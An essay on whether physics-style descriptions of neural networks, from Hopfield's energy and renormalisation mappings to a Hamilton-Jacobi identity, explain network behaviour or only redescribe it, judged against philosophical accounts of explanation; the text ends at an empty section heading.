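# Do physics-style descriptions of neural networks explain anything, or only redescribe them?

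## Neural networks described in the language of physics

Physics-style descriptions of neural networks use terms from physics, such as particles, energy, temperature, spins or phases. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training program tunes on examples until the outputs are useful. Researchers have described those numbers as magnets that align, particles that drift and cluster, blocks joined by springs, and quantum states. Some of this work has produced new results, while some restates known equations in new terms. A restatement is a *redescription* if it doesn't explain why the network behaves as it does. Redescriptions are hard to tell apart from explanations because both use the same vocabulary and often the same formulas.

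### What a network computes

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of *weights* and then applies a non-linear function to every number in the result, as Zdeborová explains in *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists*. The resulting numbers are the layer's *activations*, which form the input to the next layer. For example, a single unit might have weights 0.5 and −1 and a non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5, which passes through unchanged. Inputs of 1 and 3 give −2.5, which becomes 0. Without the non-linear step, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

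Training sets the weights. A *loss function* measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and gradient descent repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, one step is θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)). After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. Some physics-style descriptions cover how weights change during training, and others cover how activations change from layer to layer in a trained network.

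Most of today's large language models are *transformers*. A transformer takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that may be thousands long. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. The running total is called the token's *residual stream*.

*Attention heads* carry information from one token to another. For each receiving token, a head scores the tokens it can draw on, turns the scores into positive fractions that sum to one, and averages information from those tokens using the fractions as weights. It adds the result to the receiving token's residual stream. In a typical language model, a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. Other components of the layer then process each token separately.

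At the end, the model converts the last token's vector into one raw score, or *logit*, for each candidate next token. The *softmax* function turns the logits zᵢ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Attention heads apply the same function to their own scores, which is one reason why physicists have read attention as a system of spins.

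### Known equations, too many numbers

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that scientists who study other complex systems often have to infer the governing equations from observation, whereas in deep learning the "equations of motion" can be read directly. An experimenter with access to the network can also record every weight, activation and gradient. In their view, networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden.

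A network's program and weights describe it completely, and anyone who runs the program can obtain each output. But nobody can comprehend the whole description. A network that the physicist John Hopfield studied in 1982 had 30 nodes and 435 connections, while large language models can have more than a trillion parameters, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024). Which summary of those numbers is useful remains an open question.

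Researchers look for such summaries in two broad ways. Those in *mechanistic interpretability* search a trained network for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something a person can name, and for circuits that connect the features into a computation. Simon and colleagues compare this work to biology and their own programme, *learning mechanics*, to physics. Learning mechanics uses a few aggregate quantities and laws that predict their values, much as the theory of gases uses pressure and temperature and ignores the path of each molecule.

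Features and circuits preserve detail, but there can be millions of features, and people still have to judge what each one means. Aggregate quantities are compact and exact, but Simon and colleagues concede that a mechanics of learning would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. Averages can also hide important failures. For example, a quantity averaged over millions of weights may barely change even if one oddly worded sentence defeats a model's safeguards. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting tools from *renormalisation* to limit how much the discarded detail can affect the result. Physicists use renormalisation to track how a description changes as they ignore finer and finer structure. The paper is a research agenda, and the tools mostly remain to be built.

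### A relabelling that adds nothing

Suppose a language model has only three candidate next tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the softmax probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Statistical physics has a formula of the same shape. If a system at temperature T can occupy states with energies Eᵢ, the Boltzmann distribution gives state i the probability

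pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/T)

in units that make Boltzmann's constant equal to 1. Now call the three tokens "states", assign them the energies −2, −1 and 0, and set the temperature to 1. The probabilities are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They could hardly be anything else, since the two minus signs cancel and leave the softmax formula.

Some statements carried over from physics are true of neural networks. Adding a constant to every energy, or to every logit, leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens the distribution to roughly 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. But users of language models already have a "temperature" setting that divides the logits before the softmax, and anyone can work out its effect from the formula without knowing physics.

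A deeper problem is that the relabelling cannot fail. Any list of non-zero probabilities fits the Boltzmann formula at temperature 1 if each energy is defined as −ln p. A forecast of 70 per cent rain and 30 per cent dry weather gets "energies" of 0.36 and 1.20 this way, but they add no information about the weather. Since the formula fits every such forecast, the fit is no evidence that the forecaster, or a language model, resembles a physical system. A gas or a magnet follows the Boltzmann distribution because it exchanges heat with its surroundings and settles into equilibrium. A language model computes its output softmax directly from the logits, without any settling process.

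The term "energy" would start to help explain a network's behavior if the energy had a structure of its own, for instance if it were a sum of interactions between parts from which we could derive the behavior of the whole. Hopfield found such a case.

### Hopfield's energy and the Nobel Prize

The network in Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, is a memory that can complete a damaged pattern. Each of its N units is either on or off, and switches according to whether the weighted sum of its inputs lies above or below a threshold. Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, a physicist's appreciation of Hopfield's work, writes the state of unit i as σᵢ = +1 or −1 and the strength of the connection between units i and j as Jᵢⱼ. With thresholds at zero and no unit connected to itself, the rule sets σᵢ to the sign of Σⱼ Jᵢⱼσⱼ.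 Hopfield's step was to consider symmetric connections, Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ, and to define

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ

This is the energy of an *Ising model*, the standard simplified model of a magnet, in which every atom is a *spin* that points up or down and interacts with other spins. When unit i changes by Δσᵢ, the energy changes by −Δσᵢ × Σⱼ Jᵢⱼσⱼ. The rule only moves σᵢ towards the sign of that sum, so every switch lowers the energy. Because the network has a finite number of states, the energy cannot keep falling, and the network must eventually stop changing.

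Hopfield then set the connections so that the resting points would lie close to the patterns he wanted to store. Each pattern strengthens the connections between units that have the same value in it and weakens the connections between units that differ. A damaged pattern lies on the slope of a valley, and the network moves downhill from it to the stored pattern, provided that the valleys are not too close together. In simulations with 30 and 100 units, Hopfield found that a network of N units could hold about 0.15N patterns before errors in recall became severe.

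Physicists had just developed new methods for *spin glasses*, magnets with disordered interactions, and they soon applied them to Hopfield's network. As Bialek recounts, this made the rough estimate precise. For very large N, recall works up to a critical number of patterns per unit and then breaks down abruptly, in a phase transition. The physics description let them calculate this threshold, a new fact about the memory that is not apparent from the rule for a single unit.

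The translation into physics holds only when the connections are symmetric. Hopfield also simulated 30-unit networks with random asymmetric connections. Most runs still ended in a stable state, but some cycled and others wandered within a small region. He argued more loosely that asymmetry in these networks acts somewhat like temperature.

The memory and the magnet share a set of relations between parts, but the memory's units have no magnetic properties. Philosophers call this a formal analogy. In a material analogy, the two things share properties that can often be observed directly. In *Magnetized Memories*, Knuuttila and Loettgers trace the equations from the Ising model through a spin-glass model to Hopfield's network. They argue that scientists also carried over the concept of cooperative phenomena, in which interactions between constituents produce the behaviour of the whole. On their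 account, scientists learned from this concept what to look for in the new field, which they could not have learned from the equations alone.

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski's *Boltzmann machine*, published in 1985, added hidden nodes to Hopfield's network and made its behaviour probabilistic. The machine updates its nodes one at a time until the properties of the network as a whole stop changing. After that, the probability of each pattern depends on its energy through Boltzmann's equation. Training adjusts the connections to make the example patterns probable. The equation is justified here, unlike in the softmax example, because the energy is a sum over connections and the machine does settle.

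On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced in *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) that Hopfield and Hinton would share the Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The prize honours physics as a source of methods. It doesn't show whether a transformer, built on other principles decades after the work it honours, behaves like a magnet. Hopfield titled his Nobel lecture that December *Physics is a point of view* (2024).

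### Exact mappings, idealised models and analogies

Hopfield's energy is an *exact mapping*, meaning that the network and the physical system have the same equations under a stated condition. The softmax relabelling is also exact, but it explains nothing. Exactness guarantees that a result about the physical system also holds for the network, but this helps only if someone has a useful result to transfer.

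Exact mappings of whole modern networks are rare. Theorists more often study an *idealised model*, a simplified system that they know differs from the real one. The Ising model of magnets, as Zdeborová notes, omits quantum mechanics and every detail of particular materials, yet it explains the nature of the transition in which a heated magnet loses its magnetism. A counterpart in machine learning is the *deep linear network*, an ordinary network without its non-linear functions. Its output is a product of weight matrices applied to the input, f(x) = W_L … W₂W₁x. It can represent only linear functions, but its training is still non-linear because the matrices multiply one another. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues solved the training equations for specially chosen starting weights and standardised inputs. In their solution, the network learns the components of its task one after another, starting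 with the strongest. Simon and colleagues see a close parallel in ordinary networks, which often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

An idealised model can also show how to change a network's training. Theorists studying infinitely wide networks found two training regimes, and which one occurs depends on how the network scales its output. In the "lazy" regime the loss falls while the weights barely move, whereas in the "rich" regime the weights move a long way and the network forms new internal features. Both regimes also occur in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the three directions of the smaller network, but with a multiplier of 30 they hardly move.

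Results derived from a simplified model may not hold for the real system. According to Zdeborová, early physics work on neural networks assumed data without structure and at most two layers, and did not solve the gradient-based training that practitioners use. There has been progress since then, but the 2025 review *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* still describes analytical results as confined to simple networks. An idealisation can mislead when it removes the thing being studied. For example, networks in the lazy regime form no new features, and theories built on them often overestimate how much data a real network needs.

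An *analogy without derivation* is only a resemblance. Simon and colleagues compare the lazy and rich regimes to the elastic and plastic deformation of a material, which springs back after a small force and changes its internal structure under a large one. The comparison is apt and may help a reader remember the difference, but the theory uses no results about how materials deform. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, survey mean-field analyses, which replace many individual interactions with their average effect, alongside what they call "phase-transition analogies". A single paper can thus contain an exact result, an idealised model and a loose comparison, so a reader has to judge each claim separately.

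### Insight or convenient metaphor

In her essay *Is AI Physical?*, Lauren Greenspan, a researcher at Principles of Intelligence, asks whether the insights of physics are fundamental to AI systems or are convenient metaphors and mathematical coincidence. She is hopeful about physics, mainly because physicists have long experience connecting descriptions of the same system at different scales. But she cautions that theorists tend to overvalue simplicity, and that their assumptions may fail on messy web data and on networks full of engineering detail. She adds that even when a method from physics works, its success may come from mathematics or theoretical computer science rather than from anything specifically physical.

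Her later paper with Berman and others falls between the two answers. Greenspan and colleagues use renormalisation to generate questions, such as which details of a network one can safely ignore at a given level of description, and to anticipate how an interpretability method might go wrong. They do not claim that modern networks are renormalisable in the strict field-theory sense. One of their examples concerns sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into features. A larger autoencoder may split a single "scientist" feature into separate features for Einstein and Turing, which resembles how a physical description separates into distinct quantities at finer resolution. So far this is an analogy. To go beyond it, someone would have to define the scale, derive how the features should split as the scale changes, and check the result in a trained network.

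## When a new description explains and when it only redescribes

Two descriptions of a system are logically equivalent if each follows from the other, so a physics description that is exactly equivalent to a neural network's own equations cannot entail anything those equations do not. For instance, Hopfield's energy added nothing to what his update rule and symmetric connections already entailed. But without the energy, it would be hard to see that the network must come to rest, because its units can switch in an enormous number of orders.

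A new description can help by letting people derive results they could not derive before. It can also help by adding an assumption that the original equations do not contain. For example, a theorist might treat the weights of a very wide network as independent random numbers throughout training. This assumption could be false, so the theorist learns something if its consequences hold in real networks. Philosophers of science distinguish adding an assumption from pure *reformulation*, which means stating a theory or solving a problem in a different but equivalent way. They disagree about how much a reformulation can contribute.

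### Woodward's test

The philosopher James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), holds that an explanation should answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". An explanation of an event should show how the event would have differed if one of the conditions behind it had been different. According to Josh Hunt's *Epistemic Dependence & Understanding*, this requires a general statement that links the conditions to the outcome and keeps holding, at least within some range, when someone intervenes to change the conditions. Coulomb's law meets this requirement because it gives the electrical force between two charged bodies for any charges and any distance. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The intervention doesn't have to be practical, or even physically possible, as long as it makes sense.

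Woodward's account relies on interventions because a quantity can predict an outcome without explaining it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Similarly, researchers might find that some "temperature" computed from a network's weights falls whenever the network's accuracy rises. The temperature would explain the accuracy only if changing it, while leaving other things alone, also changed the accuracy.

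A network's own equations pass the test easily, because anyone can change a weight, run the program again and read off the new output. An equivalent physics description gives the same answers, so passing is only weak evidence in its favour. A more informative test is whether people can use the description to answer what-if questions that they could not answer in practice without it. The spin-glass threshold for Hopfield's memory passes this test, since people can use it to find where recall fails in very large networks without simulating them one by one.

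### Two fingers and a missing mechanism

Philosophers of cognitive science have argued about a similar problem for years, and their favourite example involves finger movements. People can wag both index fingers in time with a slow metronome either *in phase*, with matching muscles in the two hands contracting together, or in *antiphase*, with those muscles alternating. As the metronome speeds up, people who began in antiphase suddenly switch to moving in phase, but people who began in phase do not switch.

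In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz modelled the switch with one equation for the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger's cycle is ahead of the other's:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The coefficients a and b set the strength of the coupling between the hands, and the ratio b/a falls as the movement gets faster. A small deviation δ from antiphase (φ = π) changes at the rate (a − 4b)δ, so it shrinks if b/a is above ¼ and grows if it is below. The in-phase pattern (φ = 0) is stable at every speed. Researchers who added random noise to the model predicted that, just before the switch, the relative phase would fluctuate more and recover more slowly from a nudge. Experiments found both effects.

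Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein defended dynamical explanations of this sort in *After the Philosophy of Mind* (2008). On their view, scientists can explain a cognitive system by finding equations that capture how it changes over time, without first breaking it down into parts and operations. David Kaplan and Carl Craver disagreed in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argued that a model explains a behaviour only if its variables correspond to components, activities or properties of the mechanism that produces the behaviour, and the mathematical dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. Relative phase is a property of the movement itself, and neither a nor b corresponds to anything in the brain, the spinal cord or the muscles. Kaplan and Craver therefore conclude that the model describes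 the switch very well but does not explain it.

Woodward's test gives a more mixed result. The model correctly predicts what would happen if the metronome sped up, an intervention an experimenter can make, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a particular nerve pathway stopped working. It seems fair to say that the model explains why the switch is sudden, given this form of coupling, but not the coupling itself.

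Kaplan and Craver's requirement is easier to apply to neural networks than to brains, because researchers can record every activation and weight. It would rule out a "field" or "force" that nobody can trace to those activations or weights. But it does not rule out the softmax relabelling, in which each "energy" corresponds exactly to a logit and the formula matches each step of the computation. A mapping onto the mechanism may be necessary for some explanations, but a description can have one without explaining anything.

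### Explaining by showing what does not matter

Some physical models explain a real system's behavior even though they match the system badly. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discuss several in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), including the lattice gas automaton. In this model, identical particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to simple rules that conserve their number and momentum. Real fluids contain nothing like the grid, but the model's flow, averaged over many grid points, follows the Navier–Stokes equations, which also describe the flow of water and air.

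In Batterman and Rice's view, the lattice gas model explains the flow of water through a separate demonstration, often one that uses renormalisation, that a large class of systems with different small-scale details behave alike at large scales. Physicists call such a class a *universality class*, and the lattice gas can represent water because both belong to the same one. The two also share features that matter, such as conservation of momentum, but Batterman and Rice consider an explanation based only on these features incomplete because it leaves open why they matter and why the many differences do not.

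Marc Lange raised two main objections in a 2015 reply. First, belonging to the same class is a symmetric relation, so if it lets the lattice gas explain water, it should also let water explain the lattice gas, which seems wrong. Second, belonging to the class looks like a feature the model and the fluid share. If so, Batterman and Rice's account may be a version of the view they set out to replace.

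Lange's objections mainly concern what the model itself explains. They do less to weaken the demonstration that the details are irrelevant, which explains why water and air flow in the same way despite having different molecules. A similar result for neural networks might show that some behaviour does not depend on the exact non-linear function or on how training began. Researchers could test this by changing those details and checking whether the behaviour changes. A resemblance between a network and a simple physical model would not be enough, because the explanation depends on showing that their differences do not affect the outcome.

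### Same explanation, different understanding

Hunt (2020) argues in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations* that equivalent formulations of a theory give the same explanation but can give different understanding. He takes an explanation to consist of the facts in the world that are responsible for an event, and equivalent formulations agree on all the facts. But someone can understand one formulation without understanding the other, and proving that they are equivalent may take considerable insight. Understanding why something happens must therefore involve more than having the explanation.

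His main example compares two formulations of classical mechanics. The *Lagrangian* formulation describes a system by its coordinates and their velocities, and the *Hamiltonian* formulation uses coordinates and momenta. A planet orbiting the Sun illustrates the difference. If the planet has mass m and lies at distance r and angle θ, with potential energy V(r) and a dot to mark a rate of change, the two functions are

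L = ½m(ṙ² + r²θ̇²) − V(r)

H = pᵣ²/2m + p_θ²/2mr² + V(r)

The angle θ appears in neither the Lagrangian nor the Hamiltonian, which makes it an *ignorable coordinate*, so the angular momentum p_θ = mr²θ̇ stays at a constant value α. The angular velocity θ̇ changes, because the planet speeds up as it approaches the Sun, so θ̇ remains a variable in the Lagrangian. In the Hamiltonian, a physicist can replace p_θ with α, which leaves only the distance and its momentum and reduces the problem by one degree of freedom. Substituting α directly into the Lagrangian gives the term α²/2mr² the wrong sign relative to V(r), and hence the wrong orbit.

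Kareem Khalifa holds what Hunt calls *explanationism*, the view that a detailed enough account of explanations and how scientists come to know them already covers everything philosophically important about understanding why. In *Inaugurating Understanding or Repackaging Explanation?* (2012), Khalifa argued that older ideas about explanation could replace the three most developed theories of understanding "without loss". One of them treated understanding as the ability to predict how changing one variable would change another. As Hunt recounts, Khalifa replied that Woodward's account of explanation already includes this ability.

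An explanationist can respond to the planetary example by saying that the Hamiltonian helps a physicist understand a piece of mathematics better, but not why the planet follows its orbit. Hunt answers that people can only grasp an explanation through some set of concepts, so a significant change in how they understand the explanation also changes how they understand the event. Much of his argument depends on this step, and an opponent could reject it because two physicists who use different concepts might still know exactly the same reasons for the orbit. Some philosophers also deny that the formulations are fully equivalent and regard one as closer to the structure of the world. Hunt replies that explanationists cannot easily adopt this view, because their case against rival theories relies on accepting many kinds of explanation.

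Hunt and Khalifa's disagreement matters little for judging a physics description of a neural network, since neither believes that rewriting the equations adds facts about the network. Hunt's criterion is more useful here. A reformulation is significant if it changes what someone needs to know, or what it is enough to know, to solve the problem. Writing "V" for "5" throughout a calculation doesn't change either, and neither does switching from right-handed to left-handed coordinates, so both are *trivial notational variants*. In Hunt's example of a significant reformulation, one can find |xy| by multiplying x by y and then dropping any minus sign, but because |xy| = |x||y|, it is enough to know the sizes of the two numbers without their signs.

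He illustrates the point with an example from chemistry. A nickel ion on its own has five outer orbitals with the same energy. When six water molecules surround it at the corners of an octahedron, the orbitals split into a group of two and a group of three with different energies. Chemists can find this grouping by calculating all the energies, or they can derive it from the symmetry of the octahedron alone, using group theory. The symmetry argument applies to every complex with the same shape.

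By this criterion, the softmax "energies" from the previous section are a trivial variant, because calculating the probabilities still takes the same numbers, with their signs reversed. Hopfield's energy is significant because it lets us predict that the network will come to rest if we know only that the connections are symmetric and the units switch one at a time. We don't need to know the exact connection strengths or the order of switching.

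### Renormalisation and Boltzmann machines

*An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) proposed one of the best-known identifications of a neural network with a method from physics. In the simplest kind of renormalisation, a physicist divides a grid of spins into 2 × 2 blocks, replaces each block with one new spin, and repeats this on the new grid. Each step doubles the distance between neighbouring spins. The procedure averages out small-scale fluctuations and keeps the features that matter at large scales. The comparison is attractive because deep networks also seem to build general features from local details.

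Mehta and Schwab used a version of the method due to the physicist Leo Kadanoff. It adds "hidden" spins h to the physical spins v and couples the two sets through a function T(v, h). If H(v) is the energy of the physical spins, then summing over all their states defines an energy for the hidden spins:

exp(−H_RG(h)) = Σᵥ exp(T(v, h) − H(v))

The physicist adjusts T so that the free energy of the hidden spins is as close as possible to that of the original system. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(−energy) over all states.

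The network in the comparison is a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, a version of Hinton and Sejnowski's machine in which connections run only between visible units, which hold the data, and hidden units. Each joint state has an energy E(v, h), which fixes its probability through Boltzmann's formula as before. Engineers used to build deep networks by stacking these machines, with the hidden units of one providing the data for the next. Mehta and Schwab connect the two procedures with a single equation, in which H(v) now describes the probability distribution of the data:

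T(v, h) = −E(v, h) + H(v)

Substituting this into Kadanoff's formula turns the exponent into −E(v, h), and summing over v then gives the distribution of the machine's hidden units. The hidden spins therefore have exactly the same energy under renormalisation as in the Boltzmann machine.

The derivation is correct, but substituting T into the formula cancels the data's energy H. The result holds for any data and any weights, including those of an untrained machine. Mehta and Schwab note that it also does not depend on the form of E and so applies to every Boltzmann machine. For this identity, the mapping resembles the softmax relabelling, because they choose T to make the identity hold.

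They also derive a more substantive result. A renormalisation step is exact if Σₕ exp(T(v, h)) = 1 for every v, and this condition holds only if the machine reproduces the distribution of the data. Training therefore moves the machine towards an exact step. But an exact step need not summarise the data. For example, a general Boltzmann machine can have visible units that interact directly in the same way as the spins in the data, and M hidden units that connect to nothing. Its energy can be E = H(v) + M ln 2, which makes T equal to −M ln 2. Summing exp(T) over the 2ᴹ hidden states gives 1, so the condition holds, yet the hidden units take random values that carry no information about the data. A restricted machine cannot imitate correlated data in this way, because its visible units have no direct connections, but the example shows that the mapping alone does not guarantee that a network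 extracts large-scale features.

Mehta and Schwab illustrate the mapping with two systems. The first is a line of spins in which only neighbours interact, with strength J. Removing every second spin leaves a line of the same kind with a new strength J′, where tanh J′ = tanh² J. If J starts at 1, repeating this step reduces it to about 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. Mehta and Schwab use these strengths as the weights of a layered network instead of training it, so the example shows that a network can implement renormalisation but not that networks learn to do so.

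For the second, they trained a stack of machines on samples from a 40 × 40 grid of spins, at a temperature just above the one where the spins start to align across the whole grid. The layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. After training, each hidden unit responded to a compact patch of the grid, and the patches grew from layer to layer, much as blocks do in renormalisation. The network's design did not specify which spins were neighbours, but the training included a penalty that pushed weights towards zero, so that each unit would connect to only a few spins. Neighbouring spins are strongly correlated in this data, so a method that must summarise it with few connections per unit would probably select neighbours whether or not it was performing renormalisation. They also compared the patches with renormalisation blocks only by eye, and did not measure how closely the learned weights matched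 those of a renormalisation step.

Later, closer comparisons gave mixed results. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2019), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, compared one layer of a trained machine with one step of renormalisation on the same kind of magnet. Both tended to coarse-grain, but there were important differences. *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group and Deep Learning in the Ising Model* (2023) also reports block-like structure, but the layers' weights did not match renormalisation quantitatively, even for the simplest two-dimensional magnet. The review *Machine Learning for Condensed Matter Physics* (2020) had described the mapping as a very rigorous framework for explaining how deep networks learn. The mapping is rigorous, but the claim about learning depends on these experiments.

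Henry Lin and Max Tegmark claimed in 2016 that the mapping was invalid and offered a counterexample, in a paper they later extended with David Rolnick. Schwab and Mehta replied in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* (2016) that the objection rested on a misunderstanding of Kadanoff's procedure. They are right about the algebra, since the identity follows from the definition of T. But this also means that the identity holds for any data and weights, so it cannot explain why deep networks work on some data and fail on other data.

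The critics' own paper, *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016), is a useful contrast because it uses physics vocabulary just as freely. Its dictionary translates "Hamiltonian" as −ln p, "spin" as bit and "relevant operator" as feature. Defining the energy as −ln p adds nothing by itself, but Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick then assume that the energies behind real data are usually simple, for example low-order polynomials in which only a few variables interact at a time. For 100 binary inputs, an arbitrary energy function needs 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) coefficients. If at most two inputs interact in any term, 5,051 are enough. Unlike the definition, this assumption could be false for some kinds of data. It also lets us work out what would happen if the interactions in the data were arbitrary, which is that no network of practical size could learn them.

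Lin and colleagues also prove that deep networks can multiply numbers with far fewer units than networks with a single hidden layer. Four hidden units can approximate the product of two numbers to any desired accuracy, so a deep network can multiply 20 numbers in pairs with roughly 80 units, plus a few more to carry values forward. A network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2²⁰ units, which is over a million. These theorems explain one advantage of deep networks, though the proofs use ordinary algebra and calculus and little from physics.

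### An identity that holds for any weights

A more recent identification covers a larger range of networks. Miñoza, Legara and Monterola (2026), in *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning*, claim that a trained network already is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Equations of this family come from classical mechanics and describe how a quantity u(x, t) spreads and changes from a given starting state g. The version in the paper has a viscosity ε that smooths the solution. The exact result applies to a layer that computes

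f(x) = ε log Σⱼ exp((Wⱼ·x + bⱼ)/ε)

where Wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and bias of unit j. As ε shrinks to zero, the function approaches the largest of the values Wⱼ·x + bⱼ.

The derivation amounts to completing a square. For any positive time t, define a point yⱼ = 2tWⱼ and a starting value g(yⱼ) = −bⱼ − |yⱼ|²/4t. Each term Wⱼ·x + bⱼ then equals |x|²/4t − g(yⱼ) − |x − yⱼ|²/4t, which contains the squared distance between the input and the point. It follows that

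f(x) = |x|²/4t − u(x, t)

where u is the known solution of the viscous equation for a starting state concentrated at the points yⱼ. Miñoza and colleagues credit earlier work by Jérôme Darbon and others with showing that networks of this kind can solve such equations. Their own proposal is to read the identity in the opposite direction, as a description of what ordinary trained networks compute.

Miñoza and colleagues acknowledge that the identity holds for any weights, including the random ones at the start of training, so finding that a trained layer satisfies it is no evidence of what the layer has learned. The value of t can also be chosen freely. Suppose a layer has one input and two units, with weights 1 and −1 and zero biases. With t = ½, the starting state has the value −0.5 at the points 1 and −1. With t = 1, it has the value −1 at the points 2 and −2. Both describe the same layer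 with the same outputs. Unless a convention fixes t, the question of which equation the layer solves has infinitely many correct answers. Miñoza and colleagues compare this freedom to gauge freedom in physics and suggest several such conventions.

The theory's value then depends on its consequences, one of which concerns robustness, meaning how far someone can alter an input before the output changes by more than a given tolerance. Miñoza and colleagues use the viscosity to derive a safe distance that increases with ε. If the longest weight vector has length 1 and both ε and the tolerance are 1, the distance is √3 − 1, or about 0.73. They point out that the mean value theorem, a basic result of calculus, guarantees a distance of 1 in the same case without using viscosity. The simpler guarantee is never worse, so the viscous bound adds nothing as a safety guarantee, but they keep it for its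 account of how sharply the function can curve.

The theory also applies to scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as its number of parameters grows. It implies that the exponent α of this fall is at least 2/d, where d is the effective dimension of the data. Earlier researchers had found that exponents vary inversely with dimension, and Miñoza and colleagues acknowledge that those results give a stronger rate under smoother conditions. They calculate dimensions from published exponents using d = 2/α, which gives values from about 5.3 for mathematics to 26.3 for large language models. Because these dimensions are calculated from the exponents, they are not evidence for the formula. Testing it would require measuring the dimension of the data separately.

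Numerical experiments confirm the identity to about 10⁻¹⁶, the computer's rounding error, as expected if the algebra is correct. Other experiments check the error bounds, some of them in trained networks, and extend the robustness check to two standard image datasets. The theory also gives a recommended value for ε of roughly N^(−1/d), where N is the number of units. This seems the most promising place to look for an explanation, because an engineer could vary ε while holding the rest of the network fixed and see whether performance peaks near that value.

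For transformers, Miñoza and colleagues claim only a "structural" correspondence with a stated approximation error. They show that standard attention computes an average under a Boltzmann distribution, which restates the softmax formula. Attention matches the equation's solution exactly only if it is modified to score tokens by the squared distance between vectors. The exact identity covers a narrower class of layers than most language models use, although the paper's title refers to deep learning in general.

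### The baseline: a complete list of operations

A full list of a network's operations, down to every multiplication and addition, is always an alternative to a physics description of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a way to compare the two by distinguishing *valid* explanations from good ones. A valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability concerns the network itself, refers to things that really exist inside it, traces a continuous chain of causes from input to output, and makes predictions that could turn out wrong. This list meets all four conditions.

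Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss *compact proofs*, in which researchers turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about a network's performance. The brute-force way to prove such a guarantee is to run the network on every possible input. This works for a small network that adds two digits, because there are only 100 pairs to check. But prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 have about 10⁹⁴ possibilities, too many to check. Brute force gives the tightest guarantee but takes the most computation. A better explanation lets researchers prove nearly as much with far less computation, because it identifies regularities that cover many inputs at once. Nobody yet knows how to scale the method to large models and still get useful guarantees.

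Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat three qualities as especially important in choosing between valid explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness (success on observations that were unavailable when someone devised the explanation), and being *hard to vary*. An explanation is easy to vary if its supporters can adjust it to fit whatever they observe. Formally, Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives the data, minus a measure of its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small change improves the score. Many physics-style descriptions do poorly on this measure. The softmax "energies" can fit any probabilities, and Mehta and Schwab's function T can fit any machine.

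The framework requires a continuous causal chain, so general laws do not count as valid explanations on their own, and Batterman and Rice's demonstrations that details are irrelevant would not qualify. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an appeal to general laws as a virtue in an explanation, so a law from physics could improve a causal explanation without replacing it. They want interpretability researchers to look for more such laws, and they compare a researcher who only catalogues a model's features to a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact.

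Simplicity is also hard to measure. One measure is the length of an explanation relative to a background theory the reader already knows. A description in terms of spin glasses may take one line for a physicist, but other readers may need a textbook to follow it. If researchers don't count the textbook, physics descriptions will look shorter than they are. They can justify leaving it out if the same theory helps to explain many networks, because its length is then spread across those explanations.

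Hopfield's memory network shows how much detail a physics-style description can leave out. A complete account of a network with 1,000 units would list 499,500 connection strengths and every change in each unit's state. To predict whether recall will generally work, a physicist using spin-glass theory needs only the ratio of stored patterns to units. But explaining why the network failed to restore a particular damaged pattern still requires examining the connections.

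## What a successful prediction shows, and the controls it needs

A description of a network can be simple, causal and hard to vary but still false. To test a description, researchers usually use it to predict a quantity, then measure that quantity. A correct prediction supports the description only if the prediction would probably have failed if the description were false. This condition often doesn't hold for neural networks, because the same number may follow from ordinary mathematics, from patterns in the data, or from a very flexible way of matching the description to the network.

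### Results that nobody used to build the theory

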